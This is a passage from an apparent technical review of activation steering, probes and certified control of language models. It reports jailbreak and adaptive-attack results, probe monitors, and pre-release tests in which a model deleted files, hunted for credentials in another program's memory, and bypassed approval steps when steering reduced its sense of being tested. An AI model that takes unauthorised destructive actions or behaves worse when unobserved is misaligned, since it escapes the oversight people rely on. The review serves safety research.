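| Qwen2.5 7B | Induce refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Induce refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Bypass refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% |

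Three of the five models needed a weaker edit as agents than in chat. A developer who tuned the edit for one of them in chat would therefore steer the agent harder than intended, possibly beyond the range that chat tests had shown to be harmless. Llama needed a stronger edit as an agent, though this shift was no longer statistically clear in a second analysis that excluded the highest strengths. The shift for Qwen2.5 3B was too small to distinguish from zero.

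Testing the agent at one strength would not reveal this pattern. On Llama, the effect in the agent ranged from 7% to 111% of the effect in chat, depending on the strength at which Pinto compared them. A developer who moves an edit into an agent needs to retest it at several strengths.

Steering can also reduce accuracy more on hard tasks than on easy ones. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steers reasoning models to spend less time checking their own work by adding one fixed direction at paragraph breaks. On school mathematics, this cut the length of Qwen3 1.7B's output by 45.8% and its accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On the harder MATH-500 test, it cut length by 31.3% and accuracy by 3.05 points, and on competition problems accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points across all the model sizes tested. The method adds the same direction whether the next check would be useless or would find a mistake, and mistakes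 are presumably more common on hard problems.

### A floor calibrated in English

A floor raises only the activations that fall below its threshold, so the threshold has to suit the text. Yoo and colleagues tested whether the English thresholds for activation capping suit other languages. They translated role-play prompts and questions into 30 languages and recorded Qwen3 32B's activations as it answered in its default assistant role.

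For each language, they calculated the mean default activation at each of the eight layers that capping edits. They projected each mean onto the English Assistant Axis, subtracted that layer's English threshold, and averaged the eight results. The result is positive if the language's average default position is above the threshold and negative if it is below, in which case capping would raise it.

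Only English was above the floor. Among the other languages, those with a smaller share of pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of web text, tended to be further below it (rank correlation 0.831). The pattern remained when Yoo and colleagues used only the first 96 tokens of each reply, so differences in reply length do not explain it. Less training text may give the model a less distinct assistant persona in those languages, but the researchers had no access to the training data and could not test this.

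The direction of the axis also changed. Its cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969 and two Swahili runs had 0.886, so random variation accounts for only part of the difference.

Addition along the English axis nevertheless worked in other languages. Yoo and colleagues tested 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages, using a jailbreak that assigns the model an amoral persona. Steering towards the assistant reduced clearly harmful replies from 51.1% to 22.9%. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one made little difference. The gap was statistically clear at only one positive strength, where the language's own axis lowered the rate by a further 1.8 points. However, they scaled the strength to the typical size of activations in each language, so they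 did not apply the English setting unchanged.

The study measured where default activations lie but generated no text with the floor in place. It therefore shows that the floor would change ordinary replies in 30 languages, but not whether those replies would get worse. The floor might even help, because jailbreaks succeed more often in languages with less training text. The threshold comparison also covers only one model and relies on machine translations that no native speakers checked.

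Yoo and colleagues suggest calibrating the threshold separately for each language. Separate calibration would be harder when a conversation mixes languages or the model changes language partway through. At full strength on hard problems, Vitenko's smallest model switched to Chinese in 37% of its responses.

### Two ways a threshold can miss

A misplaced threshold can trigger the edit on normal text or fail to trigger it on harmful text. Suppose that in the calibration context, ordinary text has a projection of 40 and harmful text 25, and the developer sets a floor at 32.5.

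| Context | Ordinary text | Harmful text | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration | 40 | 25 | Raises only harmful text |
| All projections 15 lower | 25 | 10 | Raises both to 32.5 |
| All projections 15 higher | 55 | 40 | Changes neither |

If the activations for both kinds of text shift below the floor, the edit raises them all to the same value, as a clamp would, and later layers can no longer use this direction to distinguish the two. The languages in Yoo and colleagues' study may be close to this case. A related failure reduced Llama's capability when Herbster and colleagues' honesty edit treated many ordinary benchmark questions as dishonest.

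If all the values shift up, the floor never acts and so offers no protection. This failure is harder to notice because an inactive edit changes nothing that tests of capability or side effects could detect. Developers can detect both problems by recording how often the floor acts on ordinary text and on examples of the behaviour it should prevent. This requires examples from the new context, as when Meek and colleagues reset their thresholds before moving from coding to other tasks.

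### Do larger models resist steering?

If larger models recover from weak edits and break down under strong ones, the usable range of strengths could shrink to nothing. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 blog post, reports signs of this in Gemma 3 models. Each model had to say what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon) while a vector pointing from "hawk" towards "owl" was added to its activations. A strength counted as usable if the model answered "owl" but could still solve simple coding problems. The largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

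This very small test used one question on all the models, two more on the three smallest, and five coding problems to measure capability. On the two extra questions, the range again narrowed as the models grew. The author chose false facts to imitate steering a model away from noticing that it is being tested, but suspects that a well-known fact is unusually hard to override. Larger models may store such facts more redundantly. Commenters pointed out that the test used a basic method, and one reported no clear limit with a different method on Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters.

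Older evidence points the same way but is also weak. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that the largest effect of adding a refusal vector shrank with model size. Their fitted curve falls from about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters to 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion, so nearly all of the decline occurs between the two smallest models. The curve has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only three models, so a close fit is weak evidence about other sizes. The researchers varied the layer where they added the vector but not its strength, and the larger models may have needed a stronger vector.

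Some models can recover from steering partway through a response. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards irrelevant topics, such as body positions during a question about probability. In 3.8% of its responses, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that it had made a mistake, started again and gave a better answer. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did this in fewer than 1% of theirs. McKenzie and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training.

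The recovery may also depend on the model detecting that its text is off-topic. An unsteered model given an off-topic beginning corrected itself at least as readily as the steered model did. A safety edit that makes a reply more honest or cautious would not provide this cue, so the model might counteract it less.

Steering worked on the largest model in these studies, which is evidence against a general size limit. Vitenko's direction for shorter reasoning shortened answers to 400 mathematics problems by 30% to 35% on each of four Qwen3 models, although Vitenko chose a new strength for each. The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters, and the largest uses 22 billion of its parameters on any token. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), a more selective method improved accuracy by 1% to 3% in most tests on Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B. Among smaller models, Billa found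 that the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23 as Pythia models grew from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with little change above 2.8 billion.

Differences between model families may matter as much as size. *Steering off Course*, by Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found substantial variation. A method can also appear to work in two models for different reasons, as *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows. In Llama, a vector for the intended task had a normalised effect of 0.824, while four comparison vectors of the same length reached at most 0.085. In Qwen, the intended vector scored 0.544, but three comparison vectors scored higher, between 0.612 and 0.665, so its effect did not come from representing the right task.

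These results suggest that developers should recalibrate an edit for every model, but they don't suggest that steering stops working beyond a certain model size. The concern that the range of usable strengths narrows in larger models is most plausible for edits that try to override something the model knows well. Testing it properly would require measuring the full range of strengths for many behaviours within one model family, because choosing a new strength for each model can hide a narrowing range.

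### How each edit fails when the context changes

Most direct evidence about changes of context concerns addition. For the other edits, much of the comparison follows from their formulas.

| Edit | What it depends on | Likely failure in a new context | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | The model responds to the push as it did during calibration | Too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction | Shown across inputs, prompts, agents and models |
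| Clamp | The direction still represents the trait | Leaves much of the trait and removes other information | Inferred, though researchers have shown that directions change |
| Cap or floor | Normal text stays on the right side of the threshold | Acts on normal text or never acts | Shift in positions shown across languages, effect on replies inferred |
| Transport map | The source and target distributions stay in place | Moves activations to the wrong values | Inferred |

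Addition changes p predictably because it applies the same push to every input, but the reversals on individual inputs show that its effect on behaviour is less predictable. Conversation length may also matter, since Herbster and colleagues saw coherence decline over ten turns under addition but not under selective edits.

As shown earlier, clamping along an imperfect direction leaves some of the original differences in place. The remaining share is 1 − r², where r is the cosine similarity between the developer's direction and the right one. For the Assistant Axis, a clamp along the English direction would leave about 17% of the differences along the Spanish axis and 86% along the Swahili one. No one has tested whether behaviour follows these figures. With addition, using each language's own axis brought only a small gain, which suggests that the mismatch may matter less than one would expect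 from these figures.

Transport maps, like the other methods that *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reviews, depend on the source and target texts used to fit them. The earlier map, T(p) = 2 + ½(p − 5), was fitted to toxic text with a mean of 5 and harmless text with a mean of 2. If toxic text in a new context has a mean of 9, the best edit depends on whether the mean of harmless text has also changed.

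| New context | Desired mean | Add −3 | Transport map | Clamp to 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only toxic text moves up by 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Toxic and harmless text both move up by 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

If only the toxic text's activations shift, addition keeps the whole shift in the result, the map keeps half, and the clamp removes it. If the activations of toxic and non-toxic text shift together, addition gives the right mean, while the clamp returns them to a value that is no longer normal. A range check like the one in Linear-AcT makes matters worse because tokens above the range escape the edit. If the highest source value was 10 and the new toxic text has a spread of 2, about 31% of its tokens would escape. Makarov's reuse of a map on a quantized model did little harm, but lowering a model's precision is probably a smaller change than switching to another language or task.

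The language results look more like the second row of the table, because the assistant's normal position moves between languages. A clamp or floor set in English would pull ordinary replies in other languages towards the English position, whereas addition would keep them in the same place relative to other text in their own language.

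## What is known from models in public use

Most of the experiments described so far used open models in research settings. There is much less public evidence about edits to deployed models, and nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. It consists of a one-day demonstration in 2024, tests run before release, and a live safeguard that the company replaced within about two days.

### Golden Gate Claude

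In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge feature from Templeton and colleagues' study turned up. Users switched it on by clicking a bridge logo on claude.ai. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a post also called *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison described asking for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate". A recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels ended with a note that the bridge would remain open to pedestrians.

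The model was online for 24 hours. Anthropic called the edit "surgical" and contrasted it with a system prompt telling a model to pretend to be a bridge. The edit changed only a single feature, but the bridge appeared in answers to unrelated questions, much as the Eiffel Tower did in the later test on Llama 3.1 8B. The demonstration showed that a company could serve an edited model to the public, but it did not test safety.

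### Reading activations without editing them

Providers also use activations to monitor their models. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and produces a score, such as how likely a conversation is to concern weapons. A linear probe computes much the same inner product as a cap, but it leaves the activations unchanged, and other software acts on the score. A second check can overrule a probe's false alarm before the user notices anything, whereas a mistaken edit has already changed the reply. That may be one reason probes came into regular use first.

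Anthropic and Google DeepMind both run probes in production, and each published a paper on them in January 2026. Anthropic's probe reads activations from every layer for signs of requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It averages its scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token doesn't set it off. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% to a slower second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier. With this system, refusals fell from 0.38% of production traffic to 0.05%, and the system used a fortieth of the computation of the classifier it was compared with.

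Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests whose answers would help with cyberattacks. Probes that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, because harmless text diluted the harmful part. A version that averaged over windows of ten tokens and took the highest average missed 3%. A gate that averages over the whole prompt could miss harmful text for the same reason.

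Newer monitors translate activations into sentences. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that these tools are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason for using them is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading the text alone may catch less.

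Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a case in which a user asked Mythos 5 to search a collection of papers exhaustively, and it stopped after one search. Translations of its activations into text mentioned running out of tokens, although 2.43 million remained. Anthropic cautions that these translations can contain invented details. This kind of monitoring may help explain a failure, but correcting the failure takes a further step.

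### Steering in tests before release

Developers edit activations when they test a model before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes steering experiments on destructive actions. These were actions that a coding agent took without permission and could not easily undo, such as deleting files, overwriting a colleague's work or changing a live database. The researchers took real sessions from inside the company, cut them off just before the destructive step and let an earlier version of the model continue them many times, with additive steering at every token.

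Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or character traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" had the opposite effect. Anthropic suspects that positive emotion prompts the model to act at once, while negative emotion prompts it to stop and think. The published comparison is between steering towards each vector and steering away from it, so it does not show how much either differs from the unedited model. The tests were meant to explain the behaviour, but a developer looking for a safeguard would presumably choose the vectors for caution, because frustration or paranoia could spoil ordinary replies.

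Another result shows that behaviour does not always change steadily in one direction as steering changes. In one session, the model lacked the credentials it needed to finish a task and began searching another program's memory for them. Steering towards a feature for unsafe and risky code strongly suppressed the search because the model treated the task as unsafe and refused. Steering away from the feature also suppressed the search, but because the model never considered it and tried ordinary methods instead. In some other settings, moderate steering towards such a feature increased the bad behaviour, and stronger steering then reduced it.

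Anthropic's explanation is that these features represent both the forbidden act and the sense that it is wrong. If that is right, a cap could backfire, because removing only the highest values might take away the signal that leads to refusal and leave the lower values that represent the act. The experiments tested only addition, so this effect of a cap is a guess.

Anthropic used steering to check whether Mythos 5 behaved well only because it suspected a test. At every layer, Anthropic subtracted vectors related to being tested or observed, at a strength of 0.01, where 1 corresponds to the average length of an activation in the middle layer. It then ran the edited model through 200 simulated scenarios. One vector came from descriptions of agents that behave differently when nobody is watching. Subtracting it made the model behave worse and mention testing less often. The behaviours that increased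 most were accepting authorisation the model could not verify and bypassing approval steps. In many of the most affected transcripts, the model still identified the problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway.

The researchers also tried five vectors with no relevant meaning, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Some of these changed misaligned behaviour about as much as the main vector did, so part of the increase may come from steering itself. The steering was weak enough that the quality of the text hardly changed, and a developer who checked a live edit only for fluent output would have missed the change in behaviour.

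A separate experiment steered a different version of the model against signs that it expected a grader to score its work. The steered model flagged fewer minor decisions as judgment calls, announced less often that it was following instructions, and received a lower training reward. The edit mainly changed how the model presented its work and had little apparent effect on how it solved the problems.

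### A live safeguard, briefly

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), described a safeguard against using the model to build competing frontier language models. The safeguard would make the model less effective without telling the user, through methods such as prompt changes, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to a model's weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

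Researchers and developers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that they objected largely because a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible. By June 11, it had replaced the safeguard with a classifier that blocks the request or passes it to a less capable model. In the company's apps, the user sees which model answered. Developers who call the model from their own software get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have opted in to switching models automatically.

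Steering vectors may never have acted on live requests, since the original text named them as only one of several possible methods. Anthropic later confirmed only that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which could also describe a fine-tuned addition switched on for certain requests. This safeguard is the closest thing to a live activation edit that any provider is known to have disclosed as a safeguard, and no provider is known to be using one now. Others may exist, since this one was disclosed in a short passage of a 319-page document and was designed so that users would not see it.

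This steering was also unusual because its purpose was to reduce capability, which most steering work tries to avoid. The reduction was still hard to control. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, though the version it launched did not increase apparent distress.

Hidden edits have a practical drawback as well as an ethical one, because their mistakes are likely to stay in place for longer. When a model refuses a harmless request, the user can complain, and the developer can use the complaint to correct the classifier. If a hidden edit makes the answer slightly worse instead, the user has nothing to report.

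### What an edit costs to run

These edits take little compute. Projecting an activation of d numbers onto the direction takes about 2d operations (d multiplications and almost as many additions), and adding a multiple of the direction takes another 2d. The table gives the number of operations needed to edit all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, where d is 4,096. The last column compares this with the roughly 16 billion operations the model performs for each token, based on the usual estimate of two per parameter.

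| Edit | Operations per token per layer | All 32 layers | Share of the model's own work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition of a fixed vector | 4,096 | 0.13 million | 0.0008% |
| Linear map on each coordinate | 8,192 | 0.26 million | 0.0016% |
| Clamp, cap or floor | 16,384 | 0.52 million | 0.003% |

Clamping one SAE feature takes about as much compute as an ordinary clamp. The formula given earlier uses only that feature's reading and writing directions, so the software doesn't have to run the rest of the SAE.

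Actual delays depend more on moving data and starting extra steps on the processor. Large services also use optimisations that make activations harder to reach. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes several of them in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, which covers its work on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The company had to modify the serving software to collect activations, then built on that work to turn features up and down while the model wrote out its reasoning.

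One optimisation keeps the processors busy by merging tokens from many users' requests into a single long list. Adding a vector to the whole list would steer the model's responses to every user. To give users different settings, the software must track which request each token belongs to and look up that request's direction and strength. Storing one direction for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 0.26 megabytes at two bytes per number, whereas a separate fine-tuned copy of the model takes about 16 gigabytes.

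Another optimisation records the processor's steps in advance and replays them for each new token, which makes it awkward to add a step that runs only sometimes. The capping rule avoids this because the software can apply the same formula to every token. For a user who should get no edit, the software can set the floor so low that the formula changes nothing.

Runtime edits can also prevent a service from reusing saved computation. Many services save the results for a prompt that several users share, such as a long system prompt. An edit to the shared tokens changes those results in every later layer, so the service can't reuse them for a user with different edit settings.

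### Logs, updates and public weights

A provider that runs a cap or floor needs to know how often the edit takes effect. The software has to record the projection before the edit, because a floor gives every token below it the same value. Storing only the projection, at two bytes for each of the eight layers that capping edits in Qwen, would take 48 gigabytes for 3 billion tokens. Goodfire's full activations for that many tokens, at one layer, filled about 33 terabytes after compression. The software should also copy the records off the processor in the background, since Goodfire found that waiting for such transfers is the quickest way to slow a server down.

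Telling users about an edit is harder than telling them about a refusal. Fable 5's replacement safeguard either acts on a request or doesn't, so a notice is informative. In the tests described earlier, the released floor for Qwen acted on about a third or more of the positions in generated text. If a provider notified users every time it acted, nearly every reply would carry a notice, so the provider would need to decide how large the total change must be before reporting it.

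An edit may have a different effect after a model is updated. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. But Herbster and colleagues' honesty edits still worked after a Llama model was fine-tuned on bad financial advice. A provider should therefore repeat its tests before it carries an edit over to a new version.

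With a closed model, only the provider can apply or remove an edit, and users can't directly tell whether one is running. With public weights, anyone who hosts the model can add an edit, as Goodfire did with Kimi, or leave it out. The floors that Lu and colleagues released for Qwen and Llama therefore protect users only if the host installs them. Ablation and fixed additions can be written into the weights, but this doesn't stop a host from leaving them out if the original weights are also public. A hostile user can also reverse the sign of a published safety direction to steer the model the other way.

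## What can be proved or certified about each kind of edit

When developers call a runtime edit safe, they may be making any of four claims. Evidence for one does not establish the others.

| Subject of the claim | Example | Possible support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One projection at one layer | After the edit, p is at least 32.5 at layer 46 | Algebra |
| A learned safe set | After the edit, a classifier rates the activation as safe | Algebra, once the classifier is fixed |
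| The text | The model never gives instructions for making a weapon | A proof that covers every later layer |
| A failure rate | At most 0.1% of replies to a stated population of prompts are harmful | A random sample and statistics |

Claims about activations can hold for every possible input, including untested ones, but users see only text. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling language models, defines a steering method's effects on behaviour and usefulness only in terms of the method's output distribution. A fact about activations therefore matters only if it affects that distribution.

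### What the arithmetic guarantees

The formula for each edit determines what a developer can know in advance about where p ends up and how far the activation moves.

| Edit | New projection | Size of the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition of s | p + s, with no limit | Always \|s\| |
| Clamp to c | Always c | \|c − p\|, with no limit |
| Floor at τ | At least τ | τ − p if p is below τ, otherwise 0, with no limit |
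| Cap at τ | At most τ | p − τ if p is above τ, otherwise 0, with no limit |
| Transport map a·p + b | No limit unless a = 0 | \|(a − 1)p + b\|, with no limit unless a = 1 |

No edit can bound both the final value of p and the size of the change on every input. An activation with p = −100 must move by 104 to reach a floor of 4, and an edit that never moves it by more than 10 leaves it at −90 or below. Developers can record the usual range of p and work out the largest likely change, but the result applies only to the recorded inputs.

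A transport map also guarantees some statistics of the edited activations on the text used to fit it. If the map is a least-squares line, the edited source values have exactly the target mean. Their standard deviation matches the target's only if the sorted pairs lie on a straight line. For example, if the line explains 81% of the variance in the target values, the edited standard deviation is 90% of the target's. Neither match is guaranteed on new text, where the map moves a source mean of m to a·m + b.

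A limit on the KL divergence is different because it restricts the output directly, so it gives a guarantee about the text, though a weak one. With the limit of 0.001 per token described earlier, the total divergence over a 500-token reply is at most 0.5. If the unedited model gives a harmful reply 10% of the time, the edited model can do so at most about 57% of the time.

### How the next layer can undo a floor

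The next layer adds its own output, F(h′), to the edited activation h′. The new projection is therefore

p_next = p′ + v·F(h′) ≥ τ + v·F(h′)

If the floor is 32.5 and the next layer adds −10 along v, the projection can fall to 22.5. The floor does not limit v·F(h′), and Ahmad and colleagues found that some later components do counteract earlier signals. Repeating the floor at the next layer restores the limit there, but the layer after that can lower the projection again.

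A floor after the last layer would leave nothing to undo it, yet it still would not determine the text. Leaving aside the final rescaling, the model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the activation with that token's output vector, u:

score = p·(u·v) + u·h⊥

Here h⊥ is the part of the activation at right angles to v. Suppose the token begins a refusal and u·v = 0.2. A floor of 32.5 ensures that the first term is at least 6.5. If the other term is −9, the total can still be as low as −2.5, and another token may score higher.

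### Why a small edit has no useful bound on its effect

Addition has a known size, so a developer might hope to limit its effect on the output. That requires a Lipschitz bound. In the standard definition, a function f has Lipschitz bound K if

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K·‖x₁ − x₂‖

for all inputs x₁ and x₂, where the double bars denote length. The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant. If f is the part of the model after the edited layer, adding s along v changes the output scores by at most K·|s|. With K = 3 and s = 2, no token's score could change by more than 6, so a token that led all the others by more than 12 would still be the most likely.

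Standard transformers have no such K if their inputs can be arbitrarily large. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved this for attention, the operation that passes information between tokens, in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. A bound exists if the inputs stay within a ball of fixed radius, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction is minor because a model has finitely many possible inputs. But the known bounds grow with text length and activation size, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026).

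The resulting numbers can be extremely large. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained models whose weights they kept small enough to calculate a bound. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. For an edit halfway through that model, the bound would still be about 10¹³² if all layers contributed equally.

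The true effect of an edit is surely far smaller than this bound. Newhouse and colleagues multiplied together the worst case for each component, but one input need not reach all of them at once. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, that model's largest activation value was only 160. Better bounds are hard to find, because computing the exact Lipschitz constant is intractable in general even for simple feed-forward networks, as *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) notes, and attention is more complicated.

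Small bounds do help in simpler models. Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other about 7,619. The classifier with the lower bound stayed more accurate when they altered the images to fool it. But *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such work, reports that no transformer is known to have been certified against changes as large as those that convolutional image models can withstand.

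A developer can instead measure how an edit spreads. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compared edits to the residual stream with edits to queries, the vectors that attention uses to choose which tokens to read. At the same layer, residual-stream edits changed later activations 10 to 100 times as much. Such measurements help a developer choose where to edit, but they don't guarantee a limit on how far an edit will spread on untested inputs.

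A small Lipschitz constant K would limit how much an edit can change the output, and so limit its side effects. To show that the edit prevents harm, a developer would also need a lower bound on its effect, which a Lipschitz bound does not provide.

### Linear semantic control

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, distinguish steering, which pushes a model towards an outcome, from control, which enforces a stated limit. LiSeCo, short for linear semantic control, enforces limits on activations in four steps:

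1. A text classifier scores thousands of example texts for a trait such as toxicity, from 0 to 1.
2. For each layer, the researchers train a linear probe to predict the score from the activation x at the text's last token. The prediction is σ(w·x), where w is a learned vector and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.
3. The developer chooses a range of allowed scores.
4. As the model writes, the software checks the probe's score at each controlled layer. If the score is outside the range, the software adds the shortest vector that brings it back to the nearest limit.

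For an upper limit α, that vector is

θ = (σ⁻¹(α) − w·x)·w / ‖w‖²

Suppose w has length 2 and w·x = 3, so the probe's score is about 0.95. To lower the score to 0.5, the software must reduce w·x to 0. The formula gives θ = −0.75w, which lowers w·x by 0.75 × 4 = 3. This edit caps the activation along w, with the threshold expressed as a classifier score. A lower limit on the score adds a floor.

At every controlled layer, the edit is guaranteed to bring the probe's score within the chosen range, and no shorter edit at that layer would do so. The edits may not be the smallest possible over the whole model, because Cheng and Amo Alonso solve each layer separately to keep the calculation fast. The guarantee covers only the probe's score, and the probe can be wrong. In the middle layers, the probes classified about 90% of texts correctly for toxicity and just over 80% for sentiment.

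Cheng and Amo Alonso also prove that the guarantee would extend to text if, for every possible activation, the probe's score exactly matched the text classifier's score for what the rest of the model then writes. They acknowledge that this rarely holds. The condition also treats the text as a fixed function of one activation, whereas a real reply contains many tokens, each chosen partly at random.

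Their language experiment shows how much the two kinds of claim can differ. They trained probes on English and Spanish sentences, capped the English score at 0.005 and controlled every layer from the eighth onwards. The table gives a separate classifier's average probability that the output was Spanish.

| Prompts | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar to the training text | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
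| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

The algebra holds for every input, so Gemma's activations met the limit on both code and familiar text. But its output was usually not Spanish. Outside the training domain, Gemma often wrote in French or Portuguese, probably because a probe trained only on English and Spanish can accept any activations unlike those for English.

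The choice of layers mattered too. When the researchers controlled only one layer of Llama, the limit held at that layer every time, but the average was 0.437 for the first layer, 0.783 for the middle one and 0.400 for the last. Half the prompts in this experiment were already in Spanish, so values near 0.4 probably mean the edit did almost nothing.

### Control barrier functions

LiSeCo's safe set has a flat boundary, but harmful activations may occupy a region with a more complicated shape. Engineers who keep robots out of dangerous areas often use a control barrier function, b, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. If the state h moves with velocity u, then b changes at the rate ∇b·u, where the gradient ∇b points in the direction in which b rises fastest. The controller keeps

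∇b·u ≥ −α·b

where α is a positive constant. Inside the safe set, b may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. With α = 0.1, it may fall at a rate of 1 when b = 10 but only 0.1 when b = 1. A state that moves continuously and starts inside therefore never crosses the boundary. Outside the safe set, b is negative, so the rule forces it to rise.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, apply this idea to language models. Their method, BarrierSteer, works as follows:

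1. They run the model on harmful prompts and label each reply safe or unsafe. Every token's activation receives the label of the whole reply, so even harmless opening words count as unsafe if the reply turns harmful.
2. They train a small neural network b to be at least zero on safe activations and clearly negative on unsafe ones.
3. As the model writes, they treat the difference between the current activation and the previous token's activation as the velocity. If b is negative at the current token, they look for the closest velocity that satisfies the barrier rule.
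4. They add this velocity to the previous activation and use the result in place of the current one.

The table shows how this differs from a floor for a hypothetical barrier, b = p − 4. It uses α = 0.01, the main setting in the paper.

| Previous p | Current p | After a floor at 4 | After BarrierSteer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 5.02 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.02 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In each case b = −2, so the rule requires p to rise by at least 0.02 from its previous value. Only the first row ends inside the safe set. In the last row, p is already rising enough, so the method makes no change. A floor immediately puts every activation at or above the boundary, whereas BarrierSteer ensures only that an unsafe activation moves toward it.

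Tran and colleagues prove that the edit satisfies the barrier rule and that, under a local model of how activations move, safe activations stay safe and unsafe ones approach the safe set. The local model is the weak point because activations jump from token to token rather than moving continuously, and the calculation treats b as linear over each jump. If b curves sharply, an activation can cross the boundary in one step.

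The method also lets developers combine barriers trained on different kinds of harm. It replaces them with a smooth function that never exceeds the lowest of their values, so a positive result means that every barrier is satisfied. On Qwen2 1.5B, the share of harmful replies was 22.8% without an edit. It averaged 4.7% with one of 14 barriers and fell to 0.9% with all 14 combined. Combining linear barriers instead of neural networks gave 2.9%.

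The main tests used 80 harmful behaviours that were absent from the training data. The standard attacks came from the same nine methods that supplied the training prompts. The adaptive attack, which supplied no training prompts, searches for prompts that defeat the defended model. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Standard attacks, no edit | Standard attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no edit | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
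| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62.0 | 24.8 |

These results are strong against familiar attacks and much better than adding a fixed vector made from the same data, which lowered the standard success rate by at most 5 points. Refusals of harmless requests rose by no more than 4 points. On Qwen, the mathematics score fell from 24.9% to 13.0%, although Tran and colleagues describe the models' abilities as preserved.

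A higher α gave more protection but made the model less useful. On Qwen, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 24.8% to 2.7%, but the refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 29% to 77% and general knowledge accuracy fell from 56% to 38%.

Tran and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on the barriers having learned the right safety property, and that they apply to activations and are not strict worst-case guarantees for text. Their results on Gemma support this caution. No standard attack succeeded, but more than half of the adaptive attacks did, and that share varied widely between training runs.

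### Certifying a failure rate

Statistical certification avoids the gap between activations and text by testing the text. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) treats the whole system as a black box, so its risk bound would apply equally to a model with a floor or a steering vector. The paper's own safeguard edits no activations. It checks each claim as the model writes, then backs up and tries again when a classifier called a guardrail flags one.

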